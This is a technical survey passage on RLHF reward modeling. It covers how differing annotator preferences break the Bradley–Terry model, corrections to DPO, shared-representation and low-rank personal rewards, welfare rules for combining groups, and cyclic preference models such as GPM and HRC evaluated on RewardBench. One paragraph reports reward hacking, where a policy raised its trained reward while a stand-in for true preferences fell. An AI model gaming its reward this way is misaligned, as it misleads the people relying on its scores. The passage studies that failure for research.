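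The independence condition fails if users write their own prompts and different kinds of people ask different things. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of people and does not give a required sample size.

A less obvious weakness of the theorem is its assumption that every violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives comes from differences between people. In the example, all three pairs are tied, yet the middle response gets only 12% of the choices. If decoys also influence individuals, their choices will violate independence too, and the model will wrongly attribute these violations to hidden types.

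Chidambaram and colleagues also show that pairwise comparisons are enough, without rankings, if each person judges many varied pairs. With 1,000 features, each person must judge at least 1,000 pairs, and more to average out the randomness in their answers.

One experiment compared choices among three options with choices between two, using three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per simulated person. The method estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, trains one policy per type with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. With choices among three, the best policy's accuracy was 58.4% for both opposite types, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs. Training on the true types gave 76.0% and 77.3%. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra information in a choice among three.

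### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions can separate lasting disagreement from randomness without assuming Bradley–Terry. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two people disagree about a pair with how often one person gives two different answers. The first rate minus the second is exactly

2 × (variance across people in the probability of choosing A)

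In the earlier population, A is better by 2 for 60% of people and worse by 5 for the other 40%. Two randomly chosen people disagree 49.8% of the time, but the same person asked twice gives different answers only 13.1% of the time, a gap of 37 percentage points. If everyone had the same preferences, the gap would be zero.

People's rates of agreement with themselves and with one another about chatbot responses suggest a gap of only 2 to 5 points, though the rates come from different tasks. The formula also assumes that a person's two answers are independent, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do.

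An even split may also include people who consider the responses equally good but have to pick one. Letting them abstain shows how many there are.

Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes for deciding whether lasting disagreement and abstention on a pair exceed chosen thresholds. For one pair at 95% confidence, with true values 0.1 away from the thresholds on scales from 0 to 1, the theorem requires about 15,000 people to answer twice, 61,000 single labels and 1,000 labels with an option to abstain. In simulations with slightly clearer cases, 512 single labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds worked well, so the theorem's sample sizes are very conservative. A developer would still have to pool many pairs to make this affordable.

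### Correcting DPO with two labels per person

Shirali and colleagues use a similar idea to improve DPO. DPO treats the win rate as σ(average gap), but in a mixed population it is the average of σ(gap). Their correction adds

½ σ″(average gap) × (variance of the gap across people)

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. To estimate the variance, the developer needs to know only that two labels came from the same person. The two labels can be for different questions, because a model trained on such pairs can predict how someone would answer the same question twice. From these predictions, Shirali and colleagues calculate the variance in people's probability of choosing A, then divide it by the square of the logistic curve's slope at the average gap. The result is an approximation to the variance of the gap.

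In the two-group population, A's average advantage is −0.8. A wins 53% of the time, but DPO's formula predicts 31%. Correcting the formula with the true variance of the gap, 11.8, raises the prediction too far, to 79%. The estimated variance is only 4.0, which gives a corrected prediction of 47%.

This is a large improvement, but the ranking is still unreliable. Fitting the corrected formula to the true win rate gives A a disadvantage of 1.33, which correctly puts B first. But the formula also predicts a win rate of 52.9% if A has an advantage of 0.66, and it would take more than 250,000 judgments to distinguish that from the true 53.1%. The correction accounts for how much people's gaps vary, but not for whether a few people have much larger gaps than the rest. If five-sevenths of people preferred A by 2 and the rest preferred B by 5, the average gap would be zero and the formula would predict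 a tie, but A would win 63% of the time.

In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people, DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward.

The developer can recover the average reward gap exactly if every type of person labels every pair. Suppose two equally large groups have reward gaps of 2 and −5 between responses A and B, and one member of each group labels the pair. The odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are e² × e⁻⁵ = e⁻³, and dividing the exponent by two gives the average gap of −1.5. This method works only when the labels are unanimous, which happens 12% of the time here and would be rarer with more types. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must ignore pairs on which the types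 disagree. They suggest instead fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data.

### Why sharing a representation saves data

Fitting a separate reward to each person avoids pooling but needs far more labels than most people will give. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume that everyone cares about the same few qualities but weights them differently. A shared function ψ reduces d features to k qualities, and person i's reward is

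r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(φ(x, y))

where θ_i is a list of k personal weights.

With 1,000 people and 1,000 features, a separate linear reward for each person requires a million weights in total. If ten qualities are enough, the shared function has 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 weights and the personal lists have another 10,000. That makes 20,000 weights, or 20 per person instead of 1,000. If each weight requires roughly ten comparisons, each person would have to make about 200 comparisons instead of 10,000.

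| People | Weights per person, separate rewards | Weights per person, shared qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 510 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 |

With only ten people, there would be no savings, because any ten lists of weights already fit in a ten-dimensional space. A new person benefits most, since the shared function has already been learned and only ten personal weights remain.

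The proven saving is smaller than these counts suggest. For N people who each make n comparisons, and leaving out logarithms and the slope of the link function, Park and colleagues' bound for a linear ψ is

loss² ≤ C² × ( k(dk + Nk)/(Nn) + k/n )

where C² measures coverage. In the example, the bracket equals 210/n, compared with 1,000/n for separate rewards, so the saving is a factor of five instead of 50. The slope of the logistic curve makes matters worse. The first term contains 1/γ⁴, while the usual bound contains 1/γ². If reward gaps can reach 2, this adds a factor of 91, and the theorem no longer guarantees any saving. (The paper gives its two slope constants the same value, but by its own definitions one is the reciprocal of the other.) Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss of smaller order than √(k/n), so everyone still has to provide enough labels to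 fit their own k weights.

The theorem assumes that the k qualities describe everyone's preferences exactly and that people's weights vary in all k directions. If almost nobody in the data cares about humour, the shared function may leave it out, and then a new user who cares about it will get a poor reward model however many comparisons they make.

Park and colleagues also analyse sorting people into clusters, with one reward per cluster. Part of the loss shrinks with more data, but only as the inverse fourth root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving that part takes 16 times as many comparisons. The rest remains however much data is collected, because people in the same cluster still differ. Using more clusters reduces this remaining loss but leaves less data for each cluster.

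### When people share only part of the structure

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, allow for preferences that don't fit the shared structure exactly. They use low-rank adaptation, which changes a network's weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. One thin matrix is the same for everyone and the other is personal. Their bound for person i has the form

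loss ≤ c√( terms that shrink with more data + √T/ν + b_i )

Here b_i is the squared distance between person i's true weight change and the closest one that the best shared matrix allows. T is the average of b_i over everyone, and ν measures how strongly people's weight changes use the weakest shared direction.

The terms in T and b_i are a bias that remains no matter how many comparisons each person makes. They vanish only if everyone's true weight change fits the shared matrix, which is close to what Park and colleagues assume. Otherwise the bias can be large even when the misfit is small. If ν and c are 1 and T is 0.01, the T term alone allows a loss of 0.32, and T would have to be 16 times smaller to halve that loss.

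This bias is largest for people with unusual preferences. Suppose 99 people fit the shared matrix perfectly and one person has a squared distance of 1. T is then 0.01, but with unlimited data the bound is 1.05 for that person and 0.32 for everyone else. A higher rank would reduce the misfit but require more data.

The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with labels from the five annotators who had made the most comparisons. Personal reward models based on Llama 3 8B predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. Sharing should help most when there are many people with few labels each, so testing only the annotators with the most labels provides little evidence about its main advantage.

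*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) uses recorded facts about people, such as age and education, instead of their identities. The reward is xᵀΘφ, where x lists the facts, φ lists the response's features, and Θ is a matrix of rank r. With 50 facts and 4,096 features, an unrestricted Θ has 204,800 entries, while a Θ of rank 5 needs about 20,700 numbers. At rank 5, the loss shrinks in proportion to √((50 + 4,096) × 5/n), where n is the total number of comparisons.

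Fitting a reward function that depends on recorded facts about each person works even if each person gives only one label. It can also adjust for differences between annotators and users, for instance if students label the data for a children's product. But it fits the same reward function for any two people with the same recorded facts. If their preferences differ, the developer is again fitting one reward function to both.

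### Combining the rewards into one policy

A developer who knows each group's reward but wants a single policy must still decide how to combine the rewards. Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, give guarantees for several welfare functions, which are rules for turning the parties' rewards into one objective. They assume linear rewards with a shared representation. Lee and colleagues report that their bound matches Zhong and colleagues' when only each person's group is recorded, which implies a loss of order √((m + d)r/n) for m groups and d features. For preferences that no reward can describe, Zhong and colleagues seek a policy that wins at least half the time against any other, as Nash learning does. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort annotators into groups, fit a reward model to each group, and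 maximize the reward of the worst-off group.

These rules can give very different policies. In the two-group example with utilities between 0 and 1, A is worth 0.4 to the 60%, B is worth 1 to the 40%, and neither is worth anything to the other group. Without a KL penalty, the rules give:

| What the policy optimizes | Share of A | Utility of the 60% | Utility of the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
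| Highest product of everyone's utilities (Nash welfare) | 60% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | 71% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 29% | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Chidambaram and colleagues propose the regret rule. A group's regret is how much worse off it is than under its own best policy.

Adding 1 to the larger group's utility for both responses changes nobody's choices, but the larger group is now never the worst off, and both the worst-off rule and Nash welfare switch to answering B every time. This is why Shirali and colleagues reject both rules. The average and regret rules give the same policies as before because they depend only on differences in utility between responses. Shirali and colleagues' theorem in favour of averages covers only rules that judge a response by its own utilities alone, so it does not apply to regret, which compares each response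 with the group's favourite.

Chidambaram and colleagues compared the regret method with ordinary DPO. The regret method lowered the worst group's regret from 3.18 to 1.73 on simulated answers to opinion polls and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data.

Once a policy depends on individual rewards, annotators may also have a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues design a payment rule that makes honest reporting each annotator's best strategy. However, the rule requires annotators to state a probability for each response instead of picking one, and it assumes their preferences take a particular form.

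### What the guarantees still take for granted

Except for Saravanan et al.'s formula, these guarantees assume a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person or type instead of one for the whole population. Park et al. and Liu et al. also allow other link functions of a suitable shape, but the developer must know which one applies. An annotator still violates the model by favouring the first response, guessing on difficult pairs or changing criteria between questions, and the violation is harder to detect with fewer labels per person.

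Knowing who gave each label doesn't put people's rewards on a common scale, no matter how many questions they answer. The average and the regret rule therefore still give more influence to people who answer consistently.

Some existing datasets meet part of the requirements. The Reddit summary data identify annotators, and PRISM and PluriHarms link each person's ratings. But few datasets have the same people compare the same responses twice, and the test that had ten people repeat 75 comparisons is far smaller than the sample sizes in the theorems. Most experiments on these methods simulate the people. Chidambaram and colleagues generated choices from national poll results and invented personalities, Shirali and colleagues invented preferences about length, and Lee and colleagues used a benchmark in which different reward models provide the preferences.

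Developers could collect better data at little extra cost. When an annotator ranks four to nine responses, as OpenAI's did, the ranking contains choices among three or more responses. Splitting it into anonymous pairs discards the link between those choices, so the developer should store the whole ranking with an annotator code. Repeating a small share of questions after a few days would then show how much of the disagreement lasts.

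## Training comparisons between Bradley–Terry and its alternatives

Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model in many ways, but a developer has a reason to replace it only if an alternative works better. The clearest evidence would come from training two preference models on the same comparisons, with the same base model and compute, one with the Bradley–Terry assumption and one without. If the assumption limits performance in practice, the model without it should predict held-out preferences better, and people should prefer the responses of a policy trained using that model.

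An experiment needs to measure both the preference model's accuracy and the policy's performance. A more accurate preference model may not produce a better policy, and a policy can win more comparisons for an unrelated reason, such as writing longer responses. AuxDPO, doubly robust optimization and the removal of cycles from AI judgments have all brought gains, but each changes more than the Bradley–Terry assumption.

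### A classifier against a correct Bradley–Terry model

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 training experiments on two Anthropic dialogue datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The six base models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example responses. They varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%.

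One study compared Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier, which is given only one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The reward is the log-odds of this prediction. The classifier did better in most conditions, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The researchers used an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards and generated the preference labels from them with the Bradley–Terry formula. The preferences therefore fit Bradley–Terry by construction, so these results don't show that misfit harms it. The classifier's advantage must have another cause, probably that it handles noisy labels better.

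Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of the rewards matters. This holds for best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. They tested their reward models only with best-of-n, using n = 500, because training a policy for each of 12,000 setups would have taken too much compute.

Policy training depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose responses A, B and C have Bradley–Terry strengths of 49, 21 and 9, and annotators compare every pair equally often. A wins 77% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 23%, so the classifier gives them rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The order is right, but the gaps between neighbours are 1.22 instead of 0.85. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces the three equally often, training on the classifier's rewards gives a policy that answers A 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the true rewards. A larger β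 would correct this example, but no single β would work if the rewards were unevenly spaced.

The theorem about order also applies only when the reward model agrees with more than 85% of the labels, which no ranking can do on average if more than 15% of the labels are wrong. The classifier's advantage appeared mainly with noisy labels, so the theorem explains little of it.

The choice of pairs mattered too. If the rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed, annotators who follow Bradley–Terry pick the better response 67.5% of the time when the standard deviation is 1 and 77.8% of the time when it is 2. Comparing responses to different prompts widens the gaps between rewards, and Sun and colleagues found that this improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. But annotators then have to judge, for example, whether a joke answers one prompt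 better than a proof answers another. The simulated annotator could always make such comparisons, but people may not be able to.

### Models that can represent cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes the General Preference Model (GPM), which gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the vector is a direction on a circle, and the log-odds that A beats B are a scale factor times the sine of the angle from A to B. Three responses 120 degrees apart, with a scale factor of 0.98, reproduce a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. Vectors with more dimensions can represent more complicated patterns. GPM processes each response once, as a Bradley–Terry model does, so comparing ten responses takes 10 passes instead of the 45 needed by a model that reads two responses together.

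On four sets of artificial cycles, GPM predicted 100% of preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50.0% to 62.9%. The paper likens Bradley–Terry's results to random guessing, but three of the four are close to the maximum of 66.7% for a model that gives each response a single score, since such a model can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so GPM's perfect score is better evidence that it can represent cycles than that it would predict them in new responses.

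Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness in GPM, which can't always represent a cycle together with a dominant response that beats all its members. On a circle, responses that form a cycle must be spread all the way around, so they can't all lie within the half-circle ahead of the dominant response, as they must to lose to it. Longer vectors can represent some such patterns, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length, some cycle can't be represented together with a dominant response.

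Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds an ordinary score:

log-odds(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

One experiment used artificial sets of four responses, in which one response beats the other three and those three form a cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response dominated, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. A GPM with two-number vectors never learned the cycle. HRC found the dominant response faster than a GPM with four-number vectors and ended with higher accuracy. The experiment didn't include a plain Bradley–Terry model, which could have got at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

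### Results on ordinary benchmarks

The differences are much smaller on data not designed to contain cycles. In the original GPM experiments on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, GPM scored 7.4 percentage points higher than Bradley–Terry with Gemma 2B as the base model and 1.3 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues then retrained both kinds of model on about the same amount of data from the same source.

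| Gemma 2B, average on RewardBench | Original experiment | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| GPM, 2 numbers per response | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| GPM, 4 numbers per response | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| GPM, 6 numbers per response | 82.3% | – |

GPM's scores hardly changed, but Bradley–Terry's rose by 4.9 points, which narrowed the difference to 1.2 points. Most of GPM's original advantage therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

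Huang and colleagues' main test was *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

| Average on RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
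|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM, better of two sizes | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| HRC, better of two sizes | 57.6% | 71.0% |

HRC leads Bradley–Terry by 1.7 and 0.9 points. By a rough calculation, each average has a standard error of a little over one point, because some domains contain fewer than 200 prompts. Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise, but neither lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. Huang and colleagues treat HRC's results on Ties as evidence that it handles complex preferences better, but it leads there by two questions out of 102 with Gemma and one with Llama. HRC also led on the original RewardBench, by 2.4 and 1.5 points, so a small real advantage is plausible.

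It's unclear whether this advantage has anything to do with cycles. On both benchmarks, correct or better responses should beat the others, and a single score could in principle get every question right. Cycles in the training data might still distort the Bradley–Terry fit, and HRC might avoid some of that distortion. But HRC also differs from Bradley–Terry in limiting how extreme its scores can be and adjusting the weight of the cyclic part for each prompt. Removing that adjustment lowered the best Gemma version's score by 1.1 points, two-thirds of its lead over Bradley–Terry, but raised the score of one of the Llama versions by 0.4. Huang and colleagues also found that the cyclic part isn't purely cyclic in practice and may learn some of the ordinary ranking.

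### Do they train better policies?

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also reports results for policies trained with each preference model. In each of three rounds, the policy generated several responses to each prompt, and the preference model compared them. Training then raised the probability of responses that did well on average. Of the two training methods, SPPO averages win rates and GPO averages log-odds. GPT-4 Turbo compared the final policies' responses with its own. The table gives the policies' win rates, with and without a correction for response length.

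| Size of preference model and method | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, GPM | Corrected for length, Bradley–Terry | Corrected for length, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

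The paper emphasizes the uncorrected win rates, which are higher for GPM in every row, but after correction for length, Bradley–Terry's are higher in every row. The correction is imperfect, but these results don't show that GPM trains a better policy.

HRC did better when both it and Bradley–Terry were used with SPPO training. With preference models based on Gemma 2B, HRC's policy had a length-corrected win rate of 43.0%, against 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two tied at 40.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, HRC led by 2.7 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. The judges were again language models, but GPT-4o mini, the judge for the length-corrected results, agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 500 pairs.

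The best policy in Huang and colleagues' main comparison had a length-corrected win rate of 44.8%. Its training method changes the weights of HRC's two parts, the ordinary score and the cyclic part, from round to round. By their formula, the weights are 2 and 0 in the first round and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third, so the method relied mainly on the score. In a separate test with the Llama-based preference model, this schedule reached 41.9%, constant equal weights 40.6%, and the reverse schedule, which starts with only the cyclic part, 38.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a policy should learn general quality first and finer preferences later. The results could also mean that the cyclic part contributes little. Training a policy on HRC's score alone in every round would test this.

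Benchmark accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly. The Llama-based HRC was 13 points more accurate on RewardBench 2 than the Gemma-based one, but its policy did worse after the correction for length. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can produce a much worse policy if it comes from a different model family than the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models predict the preferences of individual users, compared reward models' ranking by benchmark accuracy with their ranking by performance in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, which was still better than for the two benchmarks it was compared with.

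### Changing the loss or adding information

Some alternatives keep a single reward for each response but learn it differently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The loss is lower when the chosen response's rating is more likely to exceed the rejected one's. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks.

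This loss allows cycles. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But when the model is used, the reward is the average rating, which is 5 for all three, so the cycle disappears. In a test on role-play conversations, Bradley–Terry had an accuracy of 66.3% and the new loss 68.1%. This gain must come from learning better averages. Bradley–Terry with an added margin between the chosen and rejected responses reached 67.9%.

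The same paper lists results for three 27-billion-parameter models from the AI company DeepSeek. One uses Bradley–Terry, one takes both responses as input together, and one is a generative judge, which writes a critique before giving a rating.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Both responses together | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 65.8% | 64.7% |
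| PPE, correct answers | 66.7% | 64.8% | 59.8% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

Bradley–Terry had the lowest average, but it best predicted human preferences, where we would expect its misfit to matter most. The model that reads both responses together was 2.5 points worse at predicting them, even though it can represent cycles.

Reading two items together can help even when preferences contain no cycles. *Robometer* (2026) trains reward models to judge videos of robots, and replacing a Bradley–Terry loss with a joint judgment of both videos raised the rank correlation from 0.325 to 0.655. The paper attributes this to the network's ability to compare details of the two videos directly. Cycles can't explain the gain, because the test checks whether the model puts the videos in a known order.

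*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but adds a second output to the reward model. The first output learns from comparisons in the usual way, and the second learns to predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Because both outputs use the same features, training on the ratings can improve the Bradley–Terry reward even if the developer ignores the second output afterwards.

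With Gemma 2B and 400,000 comparisons, adding the ratings raised the Bradley–Terry output's average on RewardBench from 68.2% to 72.8%. With 40,000 comparisons, it rose from 64.2% to 71.0%. The model trained on both comparisons and ratings also had more data, so this isn't a comparison of losses alone. With 400,000 comparisons, combining three ordinary Bradley–Terry models reached 71.0% without the extra ratings. Training on comparisons also improved the predicted ratings. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 comparisons, the predicted ratings scored 79.9% on RewardBench, against 66.0% for a model trained only on ratings.

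The extra ratings also reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards without giving better responses. Zhang and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. When they trained a policy on an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, that reward kept rising, but the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. When they trained on the combined model's reward instead, both the reward and the larger model's score kept rising.

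### What current reward models use

Bradley–Terry is still the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) describes it as the standard framework for reward models, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses it to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons.

In Malik and colleagues' published results for RewardBench 2, which cover models from 2025 and earlier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a Bradley–Terry model, scored highest with 84.1%. Two language models used as judges followed, LMUnit Qwen2.5 72B with 82.1% and LMUnit Llama 3.1 70B with 80.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. It did better than the Skywork model at mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%) but worse at recognizing responses that stay on topic.

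The previous Skywork model also used Llama 3.1 8B and the Bradley–Terry loss but scored only 73.1%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the new models' training data, a much larger dataset called SynPref-40M. The 11-point improvement is much larger than the 0.9 points that HRC gained over Bradley–Terry with Llama 3.1 8B. Other training details may also have changed, but better data evidently helped more than any change of preference model has so far.

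Comparisons are no longer the only source of rewards. A generative judge can rate a response directly, and a program can check a mathematical answer or run code. When the developer uses that rating or check as the reward, without fitting a model to comparisons, training doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry. We know of no published figure for how much of the training signal comes from such sources. The larger their share, the less a poor fit in the comparison model can limit the final policy.

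### Small errors, or errors the benchmarks miss

These results could mean that the misfit is real but small compared with other errors. Label noise changed which method won in Sun and colleagues' experiments, even though Bradley–Terry held exactly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reward hacking occurred even though success was itself measured by a single score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes failures to labels that show which response won but not why. If preferred responses are often detailed, the reward model may favour detail even where it's irrelevant, and a model that can represent cycles could make the same mistake.

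This reading is an inference from separate experiments, because we know of no single study that varies misfit, label noise and the difference between training and test prompts, and measures how much each harms the policy. In Kallus's simulations, a large enough misfit in the link function did harm DPO, so how much misfit matters compared with the other causes depends on how large it is in real data.

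The other interpretation is that current benchmarks can't reveal the misfit. Malik and colleagues chose questions with correct answers partly because human preferences are subjective, and they tried to avoid safety prompts on which users might disagree. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude many of the cases in which Bradley–Terry is most likely to fail.

Even on a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy alone can fail to show that a Bradley–Terry model predicts the wrong win rates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which calls Bradley–Terry a local approximation to a complex process, recommends also checking calibration and the behaviour of the trained policy. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts 60%, 60% and 70% respectively, so each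 win rate is off by about 10 points. But the fit still picks the more likely winner of every pair, so its accuracy on individual labels is 66.7%, the same as that of a model with perfect win rates. If the benchmark keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, both models score 100%.

Scoring the predicted probabilities against individual labels would show the difference. The average log loss, which training minimizes, is 0.652 for the Bradley–Terry fit and 0.632 for the true win rates. About 400 labels would put that difference two standard errors above zero. If only 5% of the comparisons came from triples like this one and Bradley–Terry held for the rest, it would take about 8,000 labels.
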